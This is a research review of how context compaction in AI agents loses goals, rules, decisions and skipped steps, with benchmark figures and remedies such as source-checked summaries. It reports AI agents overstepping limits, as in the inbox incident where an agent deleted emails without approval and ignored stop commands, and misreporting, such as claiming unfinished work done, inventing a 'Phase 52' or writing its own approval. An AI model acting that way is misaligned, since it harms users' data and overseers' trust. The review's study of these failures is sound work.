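A summary can make an agent less likely to go back to the source for a detail it lacks. *CliffCompaction* (2026) compares several methods on software bugs. The agent reread files 3.8 to 5.0 more times per task than with its full history when using three methods that delete old tool outputs and leave a visible gap. With summaries, it took only 1.26 extra steps of any kind. The researchers suggest that the agent accepts a plausible paraphrase and so doesn't return to the original. A report based on that paraphrase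 may read well even where it has lost the wording of an error or the exact value of a setting.

Harnesses can protect the list of files more easily by using ordinary code to keep it, as Pi does. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes OpenDev, whose harness also keeps an index of the files that the agent reads, creates, changes or deletes, and adds it to each summary. The low scores in the question test therefore apply to summaries without such an index.

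There is little evidence on test results. Chen and colleagues count test status as part of the agent's progress and give no separate figure for it. Among coding tasks with an edit before the boundary, the success rate was 86.5% if the agent had already run tests and 87.2% if it had not. Earlier test results may do little to help an agent finish, since it can run the tests again. But the shop's owner needs to know which tests the agent ran before it reported that they all passed.

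### Decisions, reasons and failed attempts

Factory asked about decisions throughout its study but did not publish a separate score for those answers. Its score for the ability to continue, which ranged from 3.67 to 3.80, combines reasons for decisions with pending tasks and the need to look things up again. *Beyond Compaction* argues that a prose summary erases the links between an agent's conclusions and the evidence behind them, though this is a design argument, not a measurement.

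A search in CompAct-Bench shows how a decision can change in a summary. The agent was looking for a seven-author article about a clinical trial. It found an article that matched the rarest clue but had eight authors, so it moved on. All twelve summaries included the number of authors. Three also included the agent's decision to rule the article out, one included the mismatch but no suggestion to check again, and eight presented the article as a possible answer.

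The agent succeeded with all four summaries that did not reopen the question, in as few as four actions. With the eight that did, it succeeded three times, after 22 to 36 actions, and ran out of actions five times. A count of retained facts would score all twelve summaries the same, because they differed only in whether the agent had already decided.

Ruling out an article is also a kind of failed attempt. Among the failed runs in the same study, settled questions were missing or open again in at most 3.6% of the summaries, which suggests that compactors often record rejected options. In the longest search, which took 145 rounds before the boundary and covered about fifty literary critics, most summaries listed the names the agent had tried. One of them was Chinua Achebe, the critic the clues described, whom the agent had dropped after a single query with no results. In ten of the summaries,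 Achebe was only one name among dozens, so a reader would have had little chance of telling that the agent had barely looked into him.

The shop agent's abandoned date rewrite was a brief detour in a job that succeeded, but in a search, rejected candidates are most of the work. The evidence on how well compaction preserves past events like these is less encouraging. *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (2026) tested three rounds of compaction on conversations, with each round shrinking the text to about a sixth. Afterwards the model could still recall 62.0% of general knowledge from the conversations, 36.3% of corrections to how it should do things, and 31.5% of facts about particular events. Failed attempts belong in that last category, but the test did not count them separately.

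The design of agent software offers further, indirect evidence. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces the compaction prompt from Codex CLI, which lists progress, key decisions, constraints, remaining work and critical data as things to include in the summary. Failed approaches are not on the list, although a note placed before the finished summary instructs the next model to avoid duplicating work. *Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch* (2026) describes a system for research agents that saves each failed attempt as a separate record instead of leaving it as a passing entry in a log. Its developers evidently thought ordinary records were not enough, but they did not measure how many failures a summary loses.

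### Skipped steps

No published study appears to have counted how often summaries mention the steps that an agent skipped. Chen and colleagues found that the agent bypassed unfinished work after the boundary or claimed to have completed it in 9.8% of the failed runs where this could have happened. This was 3.6 points more common when the summary was wrong about the agent's progress. A poor summary may therefore lead an agent to skip more work, but these figures do not show whether the summary recorded what the agent had skipped before.

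Saha documents one case in which skipped work did disappear from the record. In a second experiment, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 had to audit 64 files in sixteen phases, while the harness compacted its history 138 times. The agent skipped two whole phases and later invented a numbering that included a "Phase 52". Each later summary repeated this false account. This was a single run with far more compactions than most sessions have, so it shows that a skipped step can disappear but not how often that happens.

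### Why an event without output is easy to omit

A skipped step leaves the compactor little to summarise. When the shop's agent first runs the refund test, it adds a command, an error message and perhaps an attempted fix to the history. When it later runs the other tests without it, the output shows only passes. To record the omission, the compactor has to notice what is missing from the command or compare the output with an earlier run. The prompt in CompAct-Bench tells the compactor to focus on tool calls and their results, where a skipped test is hard to see.

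Compactors also select what to keep before anyone has asked about it. *MemSIF* (2026) measures the effect of selecting early. The original records contained 82% of the details needed for later questions, but only 44% to 51% remained after a compactor selected what seemed important. What seems important usually depends on the work ahead. Zerhoudi and colleagues propose a system that protects rules and procedures but allows past events to be discarded, and their example of such an event is "Refactored auth module yesterday".

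The agent may not be able to recover the event later in its work either. Lencevicius (2026), in *When the harness decides success*, tested agents that needed a fact from early in a task after the harness had dropped the oldest messages. An OpenAI model and an Anthropic model each succeeded in all 200 attempts when they could look the fact up again. When they could not, the OpenAI model succeeded in 15 of 200, about what guessing would achieve, and the Anthropic model in none. The harness in this test deleted messages without summarising them, but a detail that a summary omits is just as hard to recover if the agent can't find it anywhere else. The guess about the supplier's date format is a detail of this kind.

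The two models also behaved differently once the fact was gone. Across 400 attempts where it could not be recovered, the OpenAI model chose an answer 387 times and was right 31 times, while the Anthropic model never chose one. An agent writing a report could likewise guess a missing fact or leave it out.

It may help if the agent writes things down as it works. In an exploratory part of the same study, Lencevicius used a harness that summarised old messages and invited the model to take notes. The summary or notes kept the fact in 92% of attempts where the model had worked it out from clues, but in only 38.5% of attempts where it had just seen the fact. This may be because a model writes out its conclusions, which gives the compactor a sentence to copy. If so, a summary is more likely to mention the skipped refund test when the agent states at the time that it is skipping the test, and why.

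### The evidence by kind of information

The ratings below reflect how directly each study measured what summaries keep, and how far its results are likely to apply elsewhere.

| Kind of information | What tends to happen | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | The gist survives; details may not unless the harness keeps the user's words | The login example from Factory | Weak: one example |
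| Current state | Usually good enough to continue, with frequent errors about what is finished | Scores of 3.67 to 3.80 for Factory's three methods; progress errors in about half of failed runs in Chen and colleagues | Moderate: direct, but both tests have design problems |
| Exact identifiers | Often lost under heavy compaction; a check can preserve them | 40% recalled in *Facts as First Class Objects*; all critical strings kept in *Bud ContextCompact 2.0* | Fairly strong: direct, but results depend on the method |
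| Files touched | Poorly recalled from the summary alone | Scores of 2.19 to 2.45 from Factory | Moderate: direct, but from one company testing its own product |
| Test results | Unclear | Part of the progress errors in Chen and colleagues | Weak: indirect |
| Decisions and reasons | A settled decision can turn back into an open question | Eight of twelve summaries of one search in Chen and colleagues | Weak: one detailed case |
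| Failed attempts | Often listed in searches; brief detours may fade | Few lost resolutions in Chen and colleagues; 31.5% of event facts recalled in *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* | Weak: indirect, and the results point in different directions |
| Skipped steps | Can disappear; nobody knows how often | Two missing audit phases in Saha | Very weak: one run |

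## Judging what a summary adds: plans and assumptions recorded as facts

A summary can also contain statements that nothing in the agent's history established. Most compaction prompts ask for decisions, remaining work or both, but the history rarely contains a list of either. The compactor has to read the messages and tool outputs, work out where the task stands and decide what should happen next. Min and Chen therefore describe each boundary as another reasoning step, whose conclusions enter the agent's record directly.

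In the shop migration, the history before the first boundary includes the import of the supplier's orders and the output listing the new rows. From this, the compactor might write "Supplier dates are day-first" as a constraint and "Drop the old orders table" as remaining work. The first line records the agent's guess as a fact about the file. The second comes from the compactor's assumption about how a migration ends, and it leaves out the owner's rule about asking before deleting.

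Before the boundary, the agent could tell a guess from a result because the harness marks each message as coming from the user, the model or a tool. In the summary, a row count from the database, a guess and a plan all look alike. An *unsupported entry* is a line in the summary that no tool output or earlier summary establishes.

### Unsupported entries in 667 summaries

To find out how common these entries are, Min and Chen ran an agent three times on each of 90 tasks in AppWorld, a simulated world of apps and users. The agent ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, which also wrote the summaries using OpenClaw's prompt. The harness compacted the history at about 4,000 tokens, far earlier than a deployed agent would, so that even short tasks included a compaction. The runs produced 667 summaries with 26,881 entries, each a single bullet point.

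Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI that answers questions with a probability instead of text, then estimated how likely each entry was to contain information from a tool output or the previous summary. Entries that scored below 0.5 counted as unsupported.

| Section of the summary | Entries | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Exact identifiers | 14,444 | 3.4% |
| Constraints and rules | 4,183 | 11.1% |
| Decisions | 4,270 | 21.0% |
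| Open to-dos | 2,600 | 67.7% |
| Pending user requests | 1,384 | 86.1% |
| All sections | 26,881 | 17.9% |

Only 20.5% of unsupported decisions and to-dos remained one summary later, and 5.3% remained three summaries later. But the compactor kept adding new ones, so each summary contained about four. An agent may therefore act on an invented plan that has disappeared from its summary by the time it writes its report, and the only remaining trace of the plan is its results in the workspace.

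### Why the true shares are probably lower

These shares are upper bounds, because Jev often misses support that exists. Min and Chen had other language models label 300 decisions and to-dos without seeing Jev's scores. By those labels, Jev was right 96.9% of the time when it rated an entry as supported, but it recognised only 64.2% of the supported entries. The published percentages imply that these models found about 18% of the sample unsupported, compared with about 46% for Jev. The 18% is not an estimate for all summaries, because the sample drew equally on successful and failed runs.

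The figure for pending user requests is high partly because of how the study defines a source. OpenClaw always lists the user's task first under pending user requests, but Min and Chen do not count the task instruction as a source because the agent can still read it in P. One such entry per summary would account for almost half of the 1,384, and each could copy the user's words exactly.

The definition also lowers the unsupported shares by accepting the previous summary as a source, so a line invented in M_1 counts as supported if M_2 repeats it. This helps explain why the unsupported share of decisions and to-dos falls from 54.9% at the first boundary to 29.6% from the third onwards. Checking whether a tool ever reported the statement would require a stricter test.

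In the labelled sample, 90.6% of unsupported entries were correct, compared with 92.2% of supported ones. An entry counted as correct if following it would not break any of the task's checks. A next step can be sensible without a tool output to support it. Plans may still be less reliable than other parts of a summary. *CompactionRL* (2026) rated summaries from 79 software-repair runs and gave next steps an average score of 3.14, compared with 3.67 for how well the summaries preserved the task's requirements.

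### Failed runs that followed a summary entry

Min and Chen analyzed 270 runs, of which 44 failed. They set aside nine failures because the task's reference solution wrongly compared song lengths in seconds with workout lengths in minutes. Language models traced each of the other 35 failures to the action responsible. In 29 of them, the agent was carrying out a specific entry in the summary when it took that action. Tool outputs supported only four of these entries, contradicted three, and did not establish the other 22.

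In one task, the user asked the agent to reply to a friend, Leslie, with movie titles "as per their request". The agent had found a note listing movies, only some of which Leslie wanted. At the boundary, the compactor wrote the to-do "Send Leslie the comma-separated movie list by text message". This gave the recipient, the format and the channel, but left out the condition that the titles match Leslie's request. The agent then sent every title in the note. The user's original wording was still in P, but the agent followed the to-do. If the agent had reported that it had sent Leslie the movie list, its report would have matched its summary.

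Fifteen of the 29 runs failed because the summary restated the task with a different meaning. In another five, the summary added a result the user hadn't asked for. One task was only to refund a payment, but the summary added an instruction to report the resulting transaction, so the agent submitted a number as its answer and failed the check. In three runs, the summary contradicted a tool output, for example by giving the wrong amount for payments to a roommate. In the remaining six, the summary carried forward an earlier choice by the agent or presented a partial result as complete. The shop's agent would make this last mistake if its summary included "all tests pass" after a run that left out the refund test.

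One task template produced nine of the 35 failures, all with a restated task, so the failures are not independent. Counting each kind of failure once per template leaves 19 cases, 15 of which followed a summary entry.

Tracing a failure to an entry also does not prove that the entry caused it, because an agent with its full history can misread a request too. On a separate set of AppWorld tasks, the same model failed 15.9% of the time with no compaction and 23.2% with ordinary summaries. In one of those tasks, the user wanted a copy of yesterday's habit log "except I did not meditate today". The compactor recorded a decision to omit meditation, and in two of three runs the agent deleted the line instead of changing its answer to "no". In the third run, the agent got it right despite the same entry, so the entry probably made the mistake more likely but did not guarantee it.

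### Deleting entries that have no source

Min and Chen's remedy, Source-Judged Compaction, checks each summary before the agent sees it:

1. **Split.** The compactor writes its summary as usual, and a program separates it into bullet points.
2. **Retrieve.** For each entry, a keyword search finds the three most relevant short passages in the tool outputs. The program adds some of the surrounding text and pools the passages for all entries.
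3. **Score.** Jev receives the entries and passages in one request, along with the task, the latest exchange and the previous summary. For each entry it returns *p*, the probability that the entry contains information from a tool output or the previous summary.
4. **Delete.** The program keeps an entry if *p* ≥ 0.5 and otherwise removes the whole bullet point. It never rewords anything.

The remaining lines become M_t, so the compactor cannot use a deleted line as a source at the next boundary. In the habit log task, the instruction to omit meditation scored 0.15 and the program removed it. The agent went back to the user's wording and succeeded in all three runs.

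Min and Chen tested the method on AppWorld and on OfficeBench, a set of office tasks involving documents, spreadsheets and email. The table shows the percentage of tasks that the agent solved in all three runs.

| Tasks and model | Full history | Ordinary summaries | With deletion | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, GPT-5.6 Luna | 78.6 | 64.3 | 73.2 | 8.9 |
| AppWorld, MiniMax-M3 | 73.8 | 55.4 | 62.5 | 7.1 |
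| OfficeBench, GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.8 | 68.4 | 73.7 | 5.3 |
| OfficeBench, MiniMax-M3 | 72.6 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 2.1 |

The smallest gain was two of 95 tasks, and the average success rate in that setting fell by a percentage point. The AppWorld gains are more convincing, and the check cost less than a fifth of a cent per task. When the compactor judged its own entries, though, the agent did worse than with unchecked summaries in three of the four settings. Over five repetitions of the same requests, the compactor changed its answer on 8.6% of entries, compared with 2.1% for Jev.

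### What deletion does to the record

Jev's question excludes entries that contain only plans, decisions or interpretations of the task. The program kept 84.2% to 92.5% of decisions, depending on the setting, but only 28.5% to 64.9% of open to-dos.

A source check can delete a line that marks an assumption as unchecked and keep one that states the same assumption as fact. Suppose the shop's compactor writes "Assumed the supplier puts the day first; not checked". This is the line the owner most needs, but no tool output supports it, so the program would probably delete it. The line "Supplier dates are day-first" is more likely to survive, because the import's output lists orders dated 3 April, which looks like evidence. But the output has those dates only because the agent had already assumed that the day came first.

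Part of the record of the skipped refund test could survive. The note "Refund test failed: payment service unreachable" has a source because it comes from an error message, but "Run the refund test before the shop goes live" is a plan and could disappear.

Rules that the user adds later are also at risk. In both benchmarks, the task was a single instruction that stayed in the context, so the judge did not need to treat user messages as sources. Min and Chen note that it would need to in a longer conversation, and that they have not tested this change. Without it, the program could delete a user's rule such as "Ask before deleting anything" from the summary when the agent has no other copy in its context.

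Even with a single instruction, deletion sometimes removed useful information. In one AppWorld task, the program deleted a note that a text message should go only to newly registered recipients. GPT-5.6 Luna worked out the restriction again from the task, but MiniMax-M3 did not and failed in two of three runs.

If the agent never stated its assumption, the line in the compactor's summary may be the only written record of it. The stored transcript will not contain that line unless the harness saves the summary before deleting entries from it. The harness could write the deleted entries and their scores to a separate file, which would keep them out of the agent's context but let the owner read them.

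### Labelling entries as observed, inferred or planned

A compactor could instead keep every entry and label it by where it came from. In the shop example, the result might look like this:

| Entry | Label | Source |
|---|---|---|
| The import finished without errors | Observed | Output of the import command |
| Supplier dates are probably day-first; nobody has checked | Inferred | The agent's reading of 03/04/2026 |
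| Ask the owner whether to delete the old table | Planned | The owner's rule |

Several recent designs make similar distinctions. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, recommends that an agent's memory separate raw observations from extracted facts, inferences and revisions, and link each item to its evidence. *WorldLines* (2026) proposes that household robots keep separate records of events, states, beliefs and commitments, because a robot with a single text memory can't reliably tell what it saw from what someone told it. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent that operates ordinary computer programs. Its compaction summary separates supported facts from decisions and open items, and includes references to sources.

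Such labels are clearly better than deletion for a person reading the record, because they show which lines to check. It is less certain that they also stop the agent from acting on a guess. OpenClaw's headings already separate to-dos from identifiers, and the agent still carried out the faulty to-do about Leslie's movies.

*Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) tested labels more directly with an agent that granted or refused access requests based on a remembered clearance level. When the remembered level was too high, five models wrongly granted 77% of requests. A note that nobody had verified the entry cut the rate to 18% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 33% for Claude Haiku 4.5. It barely helped Llama 3.1 70B and made no difference to GPT-4o mini or Qwen 2.5 72B. An instruction not to trust the entry stopped the wrong grants, but the agent then referred every request to a person, even when the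 memory was correct.

Changing the sentence itself worked better. In a related test, when the memory stated as fact that a user, Alice, was an administrator, the five models wrongly granted 81% of requests. When it said "Alice is probably an admin", three models granted none or fewer than a quarter, and the other two granted 40%. "Reportedly" had almost no effect. Kwon's scenarios are artificial, and the five models are no longer new. Such wording had a much larger effect on GPT-5.4, which Kwon also tested. Still, "probably day-first; nobody has checked" seems a safer entry than "day-first" with a tag beside it.

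The most reliable fix in Kwon's tests was to give the model a second source. Three of the models made the right decision every time when they could check the memory against a staff directory, though the directory in these tests was always accurate. For the shop's agent, the second source would be the supplier's own description of its file.

The accuracy of labels also depends on whoever assigns them. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) gave six open models a series of word pairs in which either the user or the model had supplied the second word. When asked about a word straight away, the models always recognised their own. After a series of pairs, they correctly identified only 47.6% of their own words and 66.4% of the user's. This task is very different from an agent's work, but a compactor that makes the same mistake would label its own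 inference as an observation. The harness already records which text came from a tool, so ordinary code could attach that part of the label.

A false label can also give an entry more authority than it deserves. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, studied teams of agents that share a memory. Agents repeated a false entry in 97% to 99% of tests when nothing in the memory contradicted it. A filter that accepted only claims with an authoritative declared source cut the overall rate of repeated falsehoods to 6% to 9%, but rejected more than half of the true claims. The filter worked best where the declared source types were accurate, and false claims could pass if they were labeled with an authoritative source type.

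The next compaction can also undo the labels by rewriting "probably day-first" as "day-first". *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) found that agents did better when they could keep records of individual episodes than when they had to repeatedly merge them into general lessons. It recommends storing the two separately. For a summary, that would mean linking each label to the original message or output, so that a reader can check the entry even after its wording has changed.

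### A warning in front of the summary

Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, puts a notice before each summary instead of labelling individual entries. As Min and Chen quote it, the notice is an instruction to treat the summary "as background reference, NOT as active instructions". This approach, which needs no judge and deletes nothing, is meant to prevent mistakes like the movie message, where the agent carried out a line the compactor had written.

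However, the notice applies to every line. It turns the import result, the guess about dates and the plan to drop the old table into background reference, along with the owner's rule about deletion if that rule appears only in the summary. Hermes's compaction template, described in Nous Research's *Context Compression and Caching*, also includes next steps, so the agent receives a plan along with advice not to treat it as an instruction. Kwon's results suggest that some models would ignore a general warning and others would become too cautious, but that study did not test Hermes's wording.

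Hermes's archive may be more useful for the record than the notice. By default, the archive keeps the original messages after compaction, and the agent can search them. If the agent doubts a line in its summary, it can look for the tool output that supports it.

A person can make the same check in any stored transcript, but a matching line is not always evidence. OpenClaw saves each summary in the session transcript, so a search for "day-first" may find the sentence the compactor wrote. The owner still has to find a supplier message or tool output that establishes the date format without relying on the agent's guess.

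## Judging whether the agent still knows its instructions

A rule missing from a summary is harder to catch than an invented line, because the reader has no text to check. The agent also can't admit to breaking a rule that it can't see. Suppose the second summary in the shop migration omits "ask before deleting anything". The agent drops the old orders table after the import and accurately reports that it has removed it. The owner may take this for routine tidying, because the report doesn't mention that the agent should have asked first. An agent that has lost a rule also has no particular reason to search the transcript for it.

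### The inbox incident of February 2026

On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, wrote on X that the AI agent OpenClaw had deleted emails from Yue's inbox without permission. Willison (2026) reproduces the posts. Yue had asked the agent to check the inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". Goldman (2026) reports in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that the same workflow had run for weeks in a test inbox. The real inbox was much larger, and Yue wrote that its size triggered compaction, during which the agent lost the instruction.

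Yue's screenshot shows the agent running commands to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on its list of emails to keep. At 6:00 pm Yue asked what it was doing, then told it to stop three times over the next three minutes. The agent carried on until Yue ran to the computer and shut down its processes. Goldman writes that it deleted the entire inbox. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* quotes the agent's own account of trashing and archiving hundreds of emails. Neither article gives a count from the mailbox itself.

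The Daily Star reports that Yue then asked whether the agent remembered the instruction not to act without approval, and it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." This reply is weak evidence that the rule was in the agent's context during the deletions, because Yue's question contained the rule and the agent could have just agreed. An open question, such as "Which of my instructions are you following?", is a better test because it doesn't supply the answer. If the agent leaves out a rule, the user knows to repeat it.

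The claim that compaction caused the deletions rests on Yue's account, parts of which Yue was unsure about. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes a follow-up post in which Yue described removing every "be proactive" instruction from the agent's files beforehand, but possibly missing one. Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored three new messages telling it to stop. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that readers told Yue OpenClaw has a built-in response to a plain "stop", but each of Yue's messages contained other words.

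*The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the incident came up on the main stage of Mobile World Congress, a technology conference, where the researcher Kate Crawford called for audits that trace what an agent did and who is responsible. In a case like Yue's, such an audit would need the summary as well as the transcript to establish whether the agent still had the rule when it started deleting.

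### Repeating the incident in 100 sessions

Yue's explanation is at least plausible, because Wang, Zhang and colleagues produced the same failure in a controlled experiment (*Lost in Context Compaction*, 2026). They gave an agent a simulated mailbox of 460 emails, about 157,000 tokens in all, and asked it to suggest deletions under the rule "don't act until I tell you to". The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The harness compacted the history when it reached 100,000 tokens, using Pi's prompt, which OpenClaw also uses.

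The researchers ran the task up to the boundary 20 times. They then continued from each summary five times, each time with a different phrase that did not authorise any deletion, such as "Keep going". The agent deleted nothing before the boundary, but it deleted something in 30 of the 100 continuations.

The rule survived in five of the 20 summaries, and so in 25 of the 100 sessions. The other 15 summaries omitted it even though Pi's prompt includes an instruction to list any constraints the user has mentioned. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions without the rule (37%) and two of the 25 with it (8%). These percentages are rough because the 100 sessions share only 20 starting points and one model.

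In 47 sessions the agent had lost the rule but still deleted nothing, probably because its task was only to suggest deletions. So an agent's good behaviour doesn't prove that it still has the rule. It may break the rule as soon as it has occasion to.

When the researchers repeated the rule in the first message after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. In one of the 13, the agent wrote a statement resembling an approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time, eventually deleting eight emails. An approval that the agent wrote itself could mislead later readers of the record, especially if the next summary repeats it as the user's permission. Readers can check for an approval in the user's messages in the transcript.

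### How often a summary keeps a rule

Wang and colleagues then tested many more rules and compactors. They define a *side constraint*, much like a standing instruction, as a user's requirement that governs how a task is carried out and stays in force for later responses. They wrote 15 of these, such as "use metric, not imperial" and a ban on sending emails on the user's behalf, and inserted each one into the first user message of 50 tool-use sessions, 50 research runs and 50 chats. Most of these histories were about 100,000 tokens long. After compaction, GPT-5.4 judged whether the summary still stated the rule. A person checked 50 of these verdicts and agreed with all of them.

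| Compactor | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the last five turns, no summary | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LLMLingua-2, which deletes individual tokens | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B, Anthropic's prompt | 12.5% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, Anthropic's prompt | 2.1% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Pi's prompt | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0.0% |
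| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Pi's prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

The paper's headline figure of 17% is the plain average of these 24 results, and it describes none of the compactors well. Two of the eight methods write no summary and kept almost nothing. The four combinations that used open models averaged about 9%. GPT-5.4-mini averaged about 50%, although its tests used longer histories, of 220,000 tokens, and fewer trials. With Pi's prompt, GPT-5.4-mini kept 98% of the rules in research runs and 6.7% in chats. Each 100,000-token chat was made by joining about 128 separate conversations, so a rule from the first message had to survive many changes of subject.

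Inserted rules are artificial, so Wang and colleagues also collected 126 constraints that people had written in GitHub issues, along with the coding runs that addressed those issues. The best compactor, gpt-oss-120b with Pi's prompt, kept 28.6% of the constraints. Keeping only the last five turns preserved 17.5%, because agents sometimes restated a constraint as they worked, which put it back in the recent messages.

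Rules that appear later in the history are much more likely to survive summarising. In the tool-use sessions, gpt-oss-120b with Pi's prompt kept 36% of rules from the first user message, 57% from the middle of the history and 80% from the last message. The researchers attribute this to distance from the instruction to summarise, which comes after the history. When they halved the history to 50,000 tokens, retention rose to 59% for rules in the first message but barely changed, at 81%, for rules in the last. Repeating a rule also helps, mostly over the first ten repetitions. Rules that a user states only once, at the start, are therefore the most likely to be lost.

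The wording of a rule matters less. The same compactor kept 24.4% of rules with no special wording, 36.3% of those that began "For the rest of this session", 38.3% of those that began "This is an important constraint", and 37.1% of those that used both phrases. The phrases are easy to add, but even with them the summary lost more than six in ten rules.

Of the five types of rule, preferences, such as which units to use, tended to survive best, and process rules, such as searching the web before answering, survived least on average. Process rules are also harder to check, because a reader can see from the report whether the agent used metric units but usually can't tell whether it searched before answering. Even preferences reached only 36% with gpt-oss-120b and Pi's prompt, averaged over the three kinds of history.

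### Measuring how much of a rule's effect survives

An agent can overlook a rule that its summary contains, and it can comply by luck with a rule that it has lost. To measure the effect on behaviour, Wang and colleagues gave the model a request to which the rule applied, with one response that followed the rule and one that broke it, and recorded how often it chose the first. They did this under different conditions and combined three of the results into *effective retention* (ER):

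ER = (c_comp − c_full) / (c_ub − c_full)

Here c_comp is the compliance rate when the model works from the summary. The baseline, c_full, is the rate with a full history that never contained the rule. The upper bound, c_ub, is the rate when the researchers add the rule after the summary, immediately before the request. ER is 1 when the summary preserves the rule's whole effect and 0 when it preserves none.

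For gpt-oss-120b with Anthropic's prompt in the tool-use sessions, the three rates were 58.5%, 46.1% and 98.3%:

ER = (58.5 − 46.1) / (98.3 − 46.1) = 12.4 / 52.2 = 23.8%

The summary preserved less than a quarter of the rule's effect, although a compliance rate of 58.5% might suggest that the rule still mostly works. The model would have chosen the compliant response 46.1% of the time without ever seeing the rule.

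Compaction caused only part of this loss. Even with the full history, which included the rule in the first message about 100,000 tokens back, the model complied only 65.1% of the time, or 36% on the same scale. Two smaller models, used in place of gpt-oss-120b to answer the requests, complied more often when given the summary than when given the full history.

The result was different when gpt-oss-120b could write its own response and call tools instead of choosing between two options. On the six rules that suited this test, it complied in 73.4% of cases with the full history and 31.8% with the summary, compared with 27.8% when it had never seen the rule. The ER was 5.5%. This test is closer to an agent's real work, and most of the loss in it came from compaction.

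### Rules in long coding jobs

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* measured the same problem with stronger models and longer jobs. In ProgramBench, an agent has to rebuild an existing program from scratch, using only the program's documentation and a copy it can run but not read. The task has three rules against cheating. The agent must not copy the original's code or binary into its submission, must not use the internet, and must write an original implementation. The rules appear once, in the first message, and the compaction prompt calls for constraints that should persist. Claude Sonnet 5 checked each summary for the three rules.

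| Model | Average number of rules missing, out of 3 | Summaries missing at least one | Summaries missing all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 43% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 90% | 25% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 99% | 80% |

These averages cover every compaction in a run, and the losses grow as compactions accumulate. The averages may also be slightly too low. A person labelled 110 of the summaries without seeing the model's verdicts, and in 16 of the 21 disagreements the model had marked a rule as present when the person considered it missing.

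All three models ran in the same harness with the same prompt, but GPT-5.3-Codex usually lost every rule, while Claude Opus 4.6 never did. A user therefore can't assume a harness will keep rules with one model because it did with another.

The same researchers examined SWE-chat, a collection of real sessions between people and coding agents. From 44 sessions with at least one compaction, they extracted 269 constraints that were still in force when compaction occurred and looked for each one in the next summary. The summaries lost 19% of the constraints according to one judge and 24.5% according to a second judge from a different model family.

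The summaries dropped 6.2% of feature requirements, which specify what to build, but 35.9% of process instructions, which specify how to work, and 36.8% of scope exclusions, which specify what to leave alone. According to the paper, this is because the agent can still tell from the half-built software what to build, but not how to work.

### Why 17% and 81% can both be right

The two studies counted different kinds of instructions. The largest group in SWE-chat was feature requirements, which a summary tends to repeat when it describes the software. Most of the 15 inserted rules were unrelated to the surrounding work. The standard test also put these rules in the first message, making them as old as possible, while SWE-chat's users could have given their instructions at any point before the boundary.

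The compactors differed as well. Claude Code produced the SWE-chat summaries, whereas the 17% includes small open models and two methods that don't summarise.

The judges also applied different standards. Wang and colleagues required the summary to state the rule as an instruction, while the SWE-chat judge also accepted a summary that clearly implied it. For a rule against sending emails, a line such as "Drafts are ready for the owner to send" might pass the SWE-chat test but would probably fail Wang and colleagues' test.

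People wrote the 126 constraints from GitHub issues for the work in question, yet the best compactor kept only 28.6% of them, so artificial rules can't explain the whole gap. Much of the rest probably comes from the compactors and the stricter judge.

"Ask before deleting anything" is an instruction about how to work, and roughly a third of such instructions in SWE-chat were gone after one compaction, so neither average is a good guide for the shop's owner. That figure comes from only 39 process instructions, but they are real instructions from ordinary sessions.

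### Whether agents break the rules they have lost

A lost rule does no harm until the agent has a reason to break it. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tests agents at that point. Each run starts with a policy, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. The agent then does unrelated work, the harness compacts the history, and a user asks for something the policy forbids. A program checks the agent's tool call for the forbidden effect, so the result doesn't depend on a model's judgement.

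Seven models did nine such tasks. None of them broke the policy when they had the full history containing it. After one compaction, they broke it in 30% of runs, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for both DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. Chen had three models judge whether 81 compacted histories still contained the policy. By majority vote, 18 did. The models being tested broke the policy in none of those 18 runs and in 40% of the other 63.

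Chen also edited summaries by hand to check whether the missing policy caused the violations. GLM-5.1 broke the policy in 60% of runs that started from a summary without it, and in none after Chen added it back to the same summary.

Compaction increased violations most for arbitrary company rules, such as a spending limit or a required language. Violations of these rules rose by 50 percentage points, compared with 6 for rules against actions that models tend to refuse anyway, such as revealing a customer's social security number. Breaches of company rules are also harder to spot in a report. For example, an email to an outside lawyer looks like ordinary work to anyone who doesn't know the policy.

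In another test, Chen had one model write the summary and another continue from it. Chen ran each combination 15 times, using only the company rules, and the table shows how often the agent broke the policy.

| Summary written by | DeepSeek-V4-Flash as agent | GLM-5.1 as agent | Claude Sonnet 4.6 as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM-5.1 | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 53% | 47% |

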